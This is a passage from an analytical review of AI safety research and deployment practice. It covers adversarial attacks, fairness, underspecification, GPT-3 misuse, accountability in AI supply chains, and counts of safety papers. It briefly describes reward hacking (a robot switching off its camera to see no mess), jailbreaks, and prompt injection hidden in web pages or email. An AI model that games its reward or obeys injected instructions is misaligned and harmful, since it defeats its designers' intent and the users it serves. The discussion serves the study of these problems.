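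Many of the papers used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway.

The research also fell short by its own standards. The limit ε was supposed to keep changes invisible, but shifting a whole picture by one pixel usually counts as a large change even though it is hard to notice. Other researchers had re-examined 18 published defences and found them weaker than reported. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there were good reasons apart from security to study small perturbations, but they objected to papers that claimed to make systems safer without naming a plausible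 attacker.

At Microsoft, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine learning systems. They interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each, who in some organisations were the same person. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. Six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29.)

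These answers show what people worried about, which may differ from what was likely to happen to them. The researchers suspected that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse in 2016. Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of the subject. Other firms may well have known less, since the sample left out startups and leaned towards security-conscious sectors. One security analyst, who was more concerned about malware and fraudulent emails, called attacks on models "futuristic".

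The interviews also revealed a problem with how developers and deployers divided responsibility for defence. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts assumed that the free software libraries from large companies had already withstood such attacks. These expectations would leave the defence to the tools' developers, who could not see how each customer used the tools.

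*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) put the number of adversarial ML papers at more than 2,300 in six years. The best evidence on what attackers were doing comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Its search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

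Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers published screenshots of 100 evasive pages, and the techniques they found in the pages they examined had been known for decades.

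This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. A page that made the detector confidently wrong would not have been among the uncertain cases, and a successful attack may never reach a public database. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" when their slides return to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

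The team also found that, of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning and only three of those gave any cost in dollars. None counted the attacker's labour. Attack papers usually measured the attacker's effort in queries to the model, which can mislead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 but submitted first, so a criminal paying for people's time might prefer its method.

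An isolated model is also an unrealistic target. Facebook's spam detection had several layers. The first aimed to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few messages reached the last layer, which used deep learning.

Real attackers fooled the phishing detector with old tricks that most papers did not consider, which points to a coverage gap in the research rather than an uptake gap among firms. Few firms applied the thousands of published papers, but a defence is not useful to a firm that does not face the attacker it was designed to stop.

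This verdict is now partly out of date. Attacks on models no longer seem futuristic, because by 2025 and 2026 people were routinely attacking deployed chatbots and agents built on language models. Some wrote messages that got a model to break its rules, while others hid instructions in a web page or email that a model would read while working for somebody else. Most of these attacks still consist of ordinary text that need not resemble any harmless original, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of the old rules.

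Gradients have also become easier to use, because anyone can download an openly released model, compute an attack on it and try the resulting text on a closed one. Researchers also learned from the work on small perturbations that a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail once an attacker adapts to it. For other kinds of systems, the earlier conclusion that real attackers don't compute gradients still holds. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for software that detects network intrusions, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search for such attacks.

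### What product teams needed from fairness research

Research on fairness grew quickly in the same years. Researchers mostly defined fairness statistically and designed algorithms to measure or reduce bias. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked product teams what would help them. They interviewed 35 people from 25 teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were.

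The papers generally treated the training data as fixed and adjusted the model, whereas most interviewees considered the data first. Of the survey respondents, 21% were on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem. The most common remedy was collecting more data, which 73% of this group had done.

Knowing which data to collect was often the hard part. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the team's data, but did not know how to find them without paying people to score every essay. Customers of an image-captioning system complained that it misidentified celebrities from some countries. One of its developers didn't know what Taiwanese celebrities looked like, and so could not easily correct the system's errors for them.

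Most published methods for checking fairness required knowing each person's race or gender. Many teams had this information only for a whole school or region, if at all, so they could not apply those methods. Companies that serve American schools, for example, are typically not allowed to collect it from pupils.

Many of the metrics also suited decisions about who gets something, such as a job, but teams that worked on search engines or chatbots had to worry about stereotypes and offensive output as well. One captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". This solved the problem but made the captions less informative, and the reviewers Wagstaff described would not have been impressed by it.

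Some problems emerged only when users saw the product. An image search for "CEO" mostly returned white men, and the search team tried ways to change this. In user studies, many people disliked the idea of the company manipulating the results. A statistical definition of fairness is not enough to decide whether the team should have made the change anyway.

Of the survey respondents, 51% said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. Better papers would have helped only to a limited extent, because just 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had drawn press coverage for unfairness, so the people they interviewed were probably more motivated than most.

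The researchers struggled to get even these interviews. Some contacts feared that their company would be named in the press. Others distrusted researchers because they thought researchers had gained from criticising products publicly instead of helping to improve them. Such criticism may have been the only way to expose a problem, but it also made companies less willing to show outsiders how their systems failed.

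### Equal test scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explained one way a good test result can mislead even a team with suitable data and metrics. A task is underspecified when the training data allow several solutions that score equally well, so the usual training and testing don't determine which one the developer gets.

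A simplified retinal classifier illustrates the steps. Suppose it gives each photograph the score

s = w·a + (1 − w)·b

where a is 1 if the picture shows a lesion and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if it has a certain colour cast and 0 otherwise. The classifier reports disease when s is above 0.5. In the training photographs, the colour cast happens to appear exactly when there is a lesion, so a and b are always equal and s = a whatever the value of w. Training might therefore settle on w = 0.9 in one run and w = 0.2 in another, depending only on its random starting point.

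The developer then tests both versions on photographs set aside from the same collection. The two clues still coincide there, so both versions score 100% and the developer can't tell them apart by their scores. A clinic with a different camera photographs a diseased eye without the colour cast, so a = 1 and b = 0. The first version gives 0.9 and reports the disease, while the second gives 0.2 and misses it.

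D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in real image classifiers. They trained copies of a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, changing only the random numbers used during training. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their results varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. They found similar variation in other medical tasks and in language tasks.

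Underspecification explains how a transfer gap can arise even when the original test was sound. It also makes one successful deployment weaker evidence than it seems that a retrained copy of the same model will work. The researchers favoured adding tests for the particular conditions a model will meet, such as a new camera. Designing those tests requires knowing the conditions in advance, which is easier for the clinic than for the developer. An underspecified model will not necessarily fail in a new place, as the results from the Thai clinics show.

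### An agenda drawn up in advance

All these critics started from systems in use, or from the people who ran them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, instead described accidents that more capable learning systems might cause. Few products at the time could have caused most of them. The paper dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward.

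"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot as its running example. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path, because the reward does not depend on the vase. The paper called this a negative side effect. Designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they could not list everything else the robot should leave alone.

A more general remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. But if the penalty measures how much the room differs from its original state, the robot may also try to stop people from changing anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* therefore suggests comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stayed passive. This still requires a measure of difference that gives a broken vase more weight than a moved chair.

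Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" based its agenda partly on a few real precedents. In one earlier experiment, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The paper also cited feedback loops in online advertising.

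The remaining problems were how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, how to let it explore without causing a disaster, and how to make it work reliably in conditions unlike those in training. The last problem already affected ordinary classifiers in practice.

A survey of companies would probably not have produced this list. Siva Kumar and colleagues restricted their interviews to malicious attacks and left out reward hacking and changed conditions, so their interviews don't show how often firms had met either. Most companies at the time were not running systems that acted on their own, so they would have had few side effects of this kind to report.

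The paper's examples were at least as artificial as the subtly altered stop sign, but they depended on less specific assumptions. The stop-sign attack matters only if someone would choose it over putting a bag over the sign, whereas reward hacking can arise wherever a system pursues a measurable substitute for what its designer wants, including in products that did not exist in 2016. That made the problem worth studying early, though it did not guarantee that solutions from toy environments would work elsewhere. The AI agents that reached real systems during tests in 2026 provide one test of how well the agenda anticipated later problems, but a fair assessment would also have to include agendas from the same period that focused on problems that never appeared.

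## 2020 to 2024: language models sold as a service, and who could see how they were used

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside firms and researchers access to GPT-3, a language model that could continue, summarise or rewrite almost any text. Unlike Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals installed for a known purpose, GPT-3 had no particular purpose until a customer chose one. OpenAI therefore had to base its first safety rules on guesses about what people would do with it.

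### What passes through an API

Customers used GPT-3 through an API, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. A request to one of today's chat models normally contains the customer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The developer can change or withdraw the model, but the customer decides where an answer appears and who acts on it.

Some customers of AI services resell them as part of their own products. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the examples of exam-supervision software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition for universities, and copywriting software that repackaged GPT-3. Providers typically did little or nothing to check who their customers were or what they intended to do.

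Each party sees a different part of what happens:

| | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text of requests and answers, for as long as it keeps logs | Who the user is, what else is on the screen, what the user does next |
| API customer | Its own instructions, users and transcripts | The training data, the developer's internal tests, other customers' failures |
| User | The answer | The standing instructions, and often which model wrote the answer |
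| Outside researcher | The model's answers to the researcher's own questions | Other people's conversations |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand conversations, and fifty customers each see it once. Each of them may assume it was an isolated error. The developer's logs might contain all fifty cases, but to recognize them, its staff would have to know that the answers were wrong for those particular users.

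A model trained to refuse requests for malware will usually refuse them through the API as well as in the developer's own app. Other safeguards are built into the app rather than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) distinguishes the model from the "system-level mitigations around it". In a chat app, these can include standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, age limits, a button for reporting bad answers and checks for accounts that repeatedly break the rules. An API customer may have to write, buy or switch on its own versions.

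Large or prominent customers can get help working out what safeguards their users need beyond the defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* describes default guardrails and extra ones developed with customers such as Khan Academy, a non-profit with an AI tutor. OpenAI was still working on features that would let customers set stricter standards themselves. A small firm without such help has to work out its users' needs on its own.

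### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3 and what it found

OpenAI had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, particularly influence operations, which are organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Its guidelines and detection tools initially focused on risks that its own and others' research had led it to expect, including misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, a related model that wrote code.

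OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that, after almost two years, the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. These purposes included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse and had expected other kinds to be rarer.

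OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output as a safeguard, because people running past influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits made little difference to how often people broke its rules. The company came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

Academic benchmarks often did not reflect the problems OpenAI saw in practice. Some covered only one narrow issue, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped everything under "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions to test a model that customers wanted for writing. Benchmarks also missed erotic content, which the company had found was correlated with misuse, and did not test whether a model followed a safety instruction in its prompt.

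OpenAI responded by developing its own toxicity measures and its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, which it also used to filter training data for later models. It had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have because it first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artefact rather than a product. The separation between research and deployment therefore affected the model even though one company did both.

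The medical spam and the missing benchmark topics were coverage gaps, and OpenAI noticed them because it could see how customers used its models. Outsiders can't check its account. In the post, OpenAI gave no figure more precise than "hundreds" and said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents. Medical spam is also easier to recognise than a careful propaganda campaign, so the account does not show that influence operations were rare. It also does not cover failures that involve no misuse.

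The same post contains a good argument for research that does not start from customers' complaints. OpenAI had trained the InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions as part of its long-term work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people want. The company says the project did not begin for commercial reasons, but customers overwhelmingly preferred these models to the original GPT-3. OpenAI also considered them less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text.

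### Harm as the next person's job

Engineers were already building AI systems from other people's parts before they rented language models. For example, an academic paper might describe a method, someone else might turn it into a free pretrained model, and a contractor might adapt that model to a power plant's equipment for use in its camera system. Software engineers call this modularity, which means dividing a system into self-contained parts so that each person can work on one without knowing the details of the others.

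For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects about the harm their work might do. The practitioners consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they almost always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it.

An academic who had developed a general way to optimise machine learning models could not think of a misuse specific to it. One participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. He said "I didn't make the gun," so he did not see how he could prevent the harm.

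Another engineer had built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the components because other people had made them, and he did not expect anyone to check a demonstration for bias. He thought that the next engineer would know about bias anyway, and that the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

People who worked closer to users had more control but did not always want more contact with them. The technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The company was changing its procedures to keep him out of customer conversations. But his firm did vet its buyers, which the academic could not have done.

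These engineers mostly expected people further down the chain to deal with harm. But in security interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, a firm that rented machine learning had expected its provider to supply robust algorithms. If each side expects the other to handle a problem, a safeguard can be missing even though nobody decided to leave it out.

Widder and Nafus found that the engineers they interviewed could recognise harm when they stepped outside their professional role, and that some worried about their company's reputation. The researchers criticised ethics checklists that expect an engineer to foresee every use of a component, and favoured closer working relationships between the people who make components and those who use them. Their study is limited because they recruited partly through existing contacts and interviewed only one woman. Interviews about responsibility also can't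 show how often the division of work led to harm.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that these chains can make accountability hard to achieve. They define accountability as having to explain one's actions to a body, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. An organisation may know little about others even one or two steps away in the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". The chains also keep changing, so an accurate map of one may soon be out of date. The paper does not measure how often accountability fails, and it offers no specific remedy.

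*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that finally uses a system may not know its risks. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only in use. Better disclosure would help with a risk that the supplier knows about, but not with one that arises only when a particular model is used with a particular hospital's leaflets. No single supplier has an obvious reason to study that combination, so risks of this kind are a likely source of coverage gaps.

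### Researchers move into companies

While models became services, more of the people who studied them went to work for the companies that sold them. MIT Sloan gives an account of a 2023 paper in the journal *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who measured this shift in several ways:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
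| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading benchmark results from industry, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Universities were still doing AI research in 2020, when 62% of conference papers had no industry co-author, but they had mostly lost the ability to build the largest models. In 2021, industry models had on average 29 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as academic models. Papers involving private companies also received about twice as many citations as others, according to a finding cited in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), though this may partly reflect the companies' access to better equipment.

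Ahmed and his co-authors doubted that universities could simply do the basic research and leave applications to companies. They cited Stokes's "Pasteur's quadrant", research that seeks both basic understanding and practical use, because in AI the same models often serve both purposes. A company that dominates applied work can therefore influence which basic questions researchers pursue. They worried that commercial motives would leave some public-interest work undone, and wanted universities to have enough computing power and data to examine companies' models.

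Selling models as a service could in principle bring safety research closer to deployment. A researcher at OpenAI could learn about medical spam from the company's own records, whereas a university researcher would have had to hear about it from someone. But other people can use such findings only if the company publishes them. In their 2022 *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*, OpenAI and two other developers recommended that model developers publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse.

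Besides the trend that Strauss and colleagues described, other signs suggest that companies later became more secretive. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying publication of "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. With such a delay, outsiders may first read about a model's behaviour after its successor has come out, though the delay does not prove that the company suppressed safety findings.

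### Conversations that outsiders could read

Researchers who could not read companies' logs collected real conversations by offering the public free chatbots and asking users for permission to release their chats.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 language models, from about 210,000 IP addresses. The team collected them between April and August 2023 on its own website, which included Chatbot Arena, a service where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The team thought most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try new models.

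For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues paid for API access to the models behind ChatGPT and let people use them without an account. In return, users agreed to let the team collect and release their conversations, and the dataset contains about a million of them. The team had in effect become an API customer so that it could see how people used the models. It hosted the service on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, so an unusually large share of its users probably worked with computers. The promise of anonymity may also have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not have typed into a personal account.

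These two collections let outsiders study how people phrase requests, change their minds and try to get round a model's rules, all of which benchmarks had represented poorly. They are less useful for estimating how common a problem is. They don't include a patient describing chest pain to a hospital's chatbot, or an employee using a model inside a company's software. People with something private to ask have good reason to avoid a service that will publish the conversation. Neither dataset shows what happened after a conversation ended. Developers' own usage studies, which became more common from 2024, draw on far more typical users, but the developer decides what to count and release.

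### What companies disclose about use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 developers told the public about their main models. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point if a company discloses enough. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently, and the companies could then dispute the results. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

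Developers were much more open about their rules than about what people did with the models. They earned 69% of the available points for acceptable use policies, but 29% for the impact of their models and 25% for usage data. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

The usage category had five indicators. Anthropic earned three points, OpenAI earned one, and Google, Meta and xAI earned none. OpenAI's point was for its policy on keeping and deleting data, which does not show how people use its models.

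Even a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the developer knows how customers use its model. Writer earned all five points and IBM four, yet both told the researchers that they lacked information from deployers about how much and in what ways people used their models. Under the index, a company earns credit if it admits that it lacks information and names whoever holds it. That is a reasonable rule for measuring openness, but some of the highest scores may go to developers that don't know how their models are used.

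The index also found that eight of the 13 developers listed the protections they had added after a model's initial training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well those protections worked. A software firm that rents a model from one of the others can learn at most which protections exist, and has to test for itself whether they suit its users.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine were unchanged, and the set of companies was different. Some disclosures did stop. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues compiled the information themselves for six companies that did not submit reports, so they may have missed some disclosures. Ten other companies that they approached,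 including Microsoft and Apple, are not in the index.

### Tests of models, people and societies

Missing usage data also limits which safety tests outsiders can run. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, proposed a fuller set of tests at three levels, which it called capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

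For example, to study false medical information at the level of capability, researchers ask a model medical questions and count the false answers. To study human interaction, they observe whether people believe the answers and change their behavior as a result. To study systemic impact, they might examine whether heavy use of chatbots changes how many people go to a doctor or how much the public trusts health advice in general.

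A model's results on capability tests do not determine how much harm it does in use. A model that rarely makes mistakes, but has millions of users and is convincing when it is wrong, may do more harm than a less accurate model whose output is always checked by a nurse. Capability tests are still useful as an early check, and they are much easier to repeat than studies of models in use.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most examined the model on its own. Few dealt with the people using it or with wider effects on society. There were hardly any tests for several kinds of social and ethical risk, and few for images, audio or video. Other researchers made larger counts of safety papers and tests in 2025 and 2026.

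Much of the imbalance probably comes from how much work each kind of study takes. Anyone with an API key can run a capability test in an afternoon, whereas a study of human interaction needs participants, consent and usually an ethics review. Changes in society also have many causes, so even a team with perfect records might struggle to show that a chatbot caused one. But access to data matters too. To find out whether patients who ask a chatbot about chest pain reach hospital later than others, researchers would have to link the conversations to medical records, and the developer, the software firm and the hospital each hold only part of that information.

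## 2025 and 2026: counts of what safety papers and tests cover

The cases so far show that particular problems went unstudied, but not how common such gaps are. Several teams have tried to find out by counting papers, release reports and benchmarks. Strauss and colleagues report that only 4% of generative AI papers from leading companies deal with high-risk areas such as medicine and finance. The implications of this figure for safety research depend on what they counted.

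### Sorting 9,439 papers

The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about models that write text, from January 2020 to March 2025. Their authors worked at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most of the records came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers and left out work that companies published only on their own websites, so the team also copied the research pages of Anthropic and OpenAI.

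To find the safety papers, the team first kept only those with words such as "safety", "bias", "control" and "evaluation" in their titles or abstracts, which removed about half of the collection. The team then used a language model to select the papers that dealt with making AI safer or more reliable, which left 1,178. The paper names this model in three different ways, which makes the sorting harder to repeat.

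The language model also put each safety paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias. Because each paper could have only one category, some were classified oddly. For example, several papers about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users too readily, were put under alignment, even though sycophancy belonged to the category for post-deployment risks.

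Many of the papers had authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit according to each institution's share of the authors. Suppose ten people write a paper, of whom four work at Google DeepMind, one at Stanford and five at institutions outside the sample. Google DeepMind gets 0.4 of a paper, Stanford gets 0.1, and the other half is not counted. If the paper has 200 citations, Google DeepMind gets 80 and Stanford gets 20. Without this adjustment, a paper with one Microsoft author out of fifty would count as much for Microsoft as one written entirely by its staff.

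After the adjustment, 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers were safety papers, or about one in six, compared with 438 of the universities' 3,578, or about one in eight. These totals include the safety papers, but the row labelled "All Generative AI" in the team's table appears to leave them out. Before adjustment, that row lists 6,104 academic and 2,157 company papers, which add up to 9,439 only with the 1,178 safety papers. Dividing the 255 company safety papers by the row's adjusted company figure would give 20% instead of 17%.

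Company papers received 78 citations each on average, compared with 22 for academic papers. The real difference may be larger, because the main paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which had about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data. OpenAI's other papers had 17,709 citations in total.

### What the 4% is a share of

For the 4% figure, Strauss and colleagues did not use the eight safety categories. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight high-risk areas:

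| Area | Academic papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
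| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

They give totals of 67 company papers and 217 academic papers, which are 4% of 1,527 and 6% of 3,578. (The rows add up to slightly more, perhaps because of rounding or because some papers fit two areas.)

Both percentages are therefore shares of all generative AI research, including papers on training models faster or generating better images. There is no reason to expect most of those papers to mention hospitals or fraud. The team's blog post, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), treats all of this research as safety research when it says that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before deployment.

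We can use the last column of the table to estimate roughly how many safety papers touched on a high-risk area. In medicine, for example, 26% of the 62 papers is about 16 safety papers. The same calculation for every area gives a total of about 114, which is 16%, or roughly one in six, of the 693 safety papers in the adjusted sample. This estimate combines companies and universities, because the column does, and it may count some papers twice. One in six could still be too few, but it is about four times one in twenty-five.

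### Topics and evidence from use

A keyword search can identify a paper's topic, but not whether the paper uses evidence from deployment. A paper that tests a model on invented questions about hospital bills would count as medical even if no hospital took part. "Reward-hacking" is one of the behavioural keywords, although researchers can study it entirely in training. But a paper about a million real conversations, such as *WildChat*, would count only if its title or abstract contained one of the chosen words. The team lists "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician" as medical keywords. If the team used no others, the search would have missed papers that mention only doctors and patients.

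In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues report a check that came closer to measuring post-deployment research. They used two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, to look for testing papers that involved real-world logs, user studies or live monitoring. Around 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with post-deployment issues, with little difference between companies and universities. The check was rough because it relied on titles and abstracts and both models left many papers unclassified. It suggests that most testing research does not study systems in use, but that the split is much less lopsided than 96 to 4.

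Some of Strauss and colleagues' narrower findings are more persuasive. None of the 22 papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.ai, which offers chatbot companions. They also found only four papers on moderation and filtering. Judging by their titles, two are about screening Google's advertisements, one is about open-source software projects and one is about toxic content. Possibly none examined the guardrails around a deployed chatbot, which would be a serious gap in coverage. However, companies may well study their guardrails without publishing the results.

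### Explanations for the gap

Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' choice of research topics to two influences. One is commercial pressure, which discourages research that could make a product look bad. The other is concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They think this concern leads researchers to look for danger inside the model and neglect how people use it. Strauss and colleagues repeat both explanations in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, published in *IEEE Access* in 2026. They argue for these explanations but do not measure either influence, and a count of topics can't show why researchers chose them.

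The commercial explanation does not easily account for the academic results. Universities do not sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers covered the high-risk areas. The team would probably reply that university researchers lack access to company logs. This is plausible, and one test would be whether university groups publish more on these areas once they obtain such logs.

Commercial pressure may also push research towards problems that arise when products are used. Academic papers outnumbered company papers by 2.3 to one overall and by about six to one on medicine and misinformation, but the numbers were almost equal on accuracy. Companies therefore devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. Customers quickly notice when a product invents facts, and they may stop paying for it. A company has less to gain from learning whether its product spreads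 misinformation to people who aren't its customers.

Researchers do not seem to lose citations by choosing these subjects. Company papers in the eight areas averaged about 75 citations, compared with 78 for all company papers on generative AI. Academic papers in these areas averaged about 23, compared with 22 for all academic papers on generative AI. A few popular papers may account for much of these averages, and citations don't measure how hard it was to obtain data or get a paper accepted. Still, the pattern differs from what Sambasivan and colleagues heard from practitioners, who thought careful data work would not advance their careers.

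In an earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked more directly at companies' incentives. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

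The largest group, 39% of the papers, was about better ways to train models on human feedback. Researchers first developed this training for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, as OpenAI found when customers preferred InstructGPT. Another 24% were about interpretability, which means working out how a model arrives at its answers by studying its internal numbers. Companies had some reason to fund that too, because several governments were considering rules requiring automated decisions to be explainable.

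Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting, and none on limiting the damage from a model that does not share its developer's aims. They did not expect companies' incentive to study interacting systems to grow much. Strauss and colleagues, whose sample ran until March 2025, also noted little work on AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. Pre-deployment research therefore had gaps of its own, in areas that would matter more as agents spread.

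This earlier count can't show that companies neglected deployment, because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on systems already in use. They also had to leave out unpublished work. Companies may keep safety research private because publishing it would help competitors or attackers, or because writing a paper takes time.

Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies are becoming more secretive, which may explain why Google DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. But output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which company secrecy does not explain. Part of the drop might come from delays in adding new papers to the database.

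### Reports that come with a model

Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. If companies publish their work on social harms in system cards, a count of papers would understate how much of that work they do.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, checked this for a much larger group of developers. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models, including system cards, technical reports and blog posts. They also examined 248 sources that appeared after the models' release, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. Their searches ran from July to October 2025.

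Reuel and colleagues looked for seven kinds of information: bias, handling of sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They found that developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. Adding system cards to the count of papers would therefore probably not change the impression that companies pay little attention to bias. It might change the impression of how much attention they pay to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which the study did not cover.

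Outsiders can't fill all of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer can say with authority how much its infrastructure cost or where its training data came from. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers wanted them or a rule required them.

Most of this outside work would not count as post-deployment research, even though it took place after release. A university team that runs a set of bias questions on a public model, for example, still works under test conditions. Reuel and colleagues chose to review only properties that researchers can assess without knowing how people will use a model, so they left out effects on trust or inequality. They found that independent researchers often test released models more thoroughly than the developers do, but this is not evidence that either group knows much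 about how people use the models. Some members of the large team disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample, and the team applied the same procedure to all of these.

### What 210 safety benchmarks look for

Benchmarks matter more than most papers because developers and customers use the scores to compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them, including tests of bias, privacy and resistance to attack. They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

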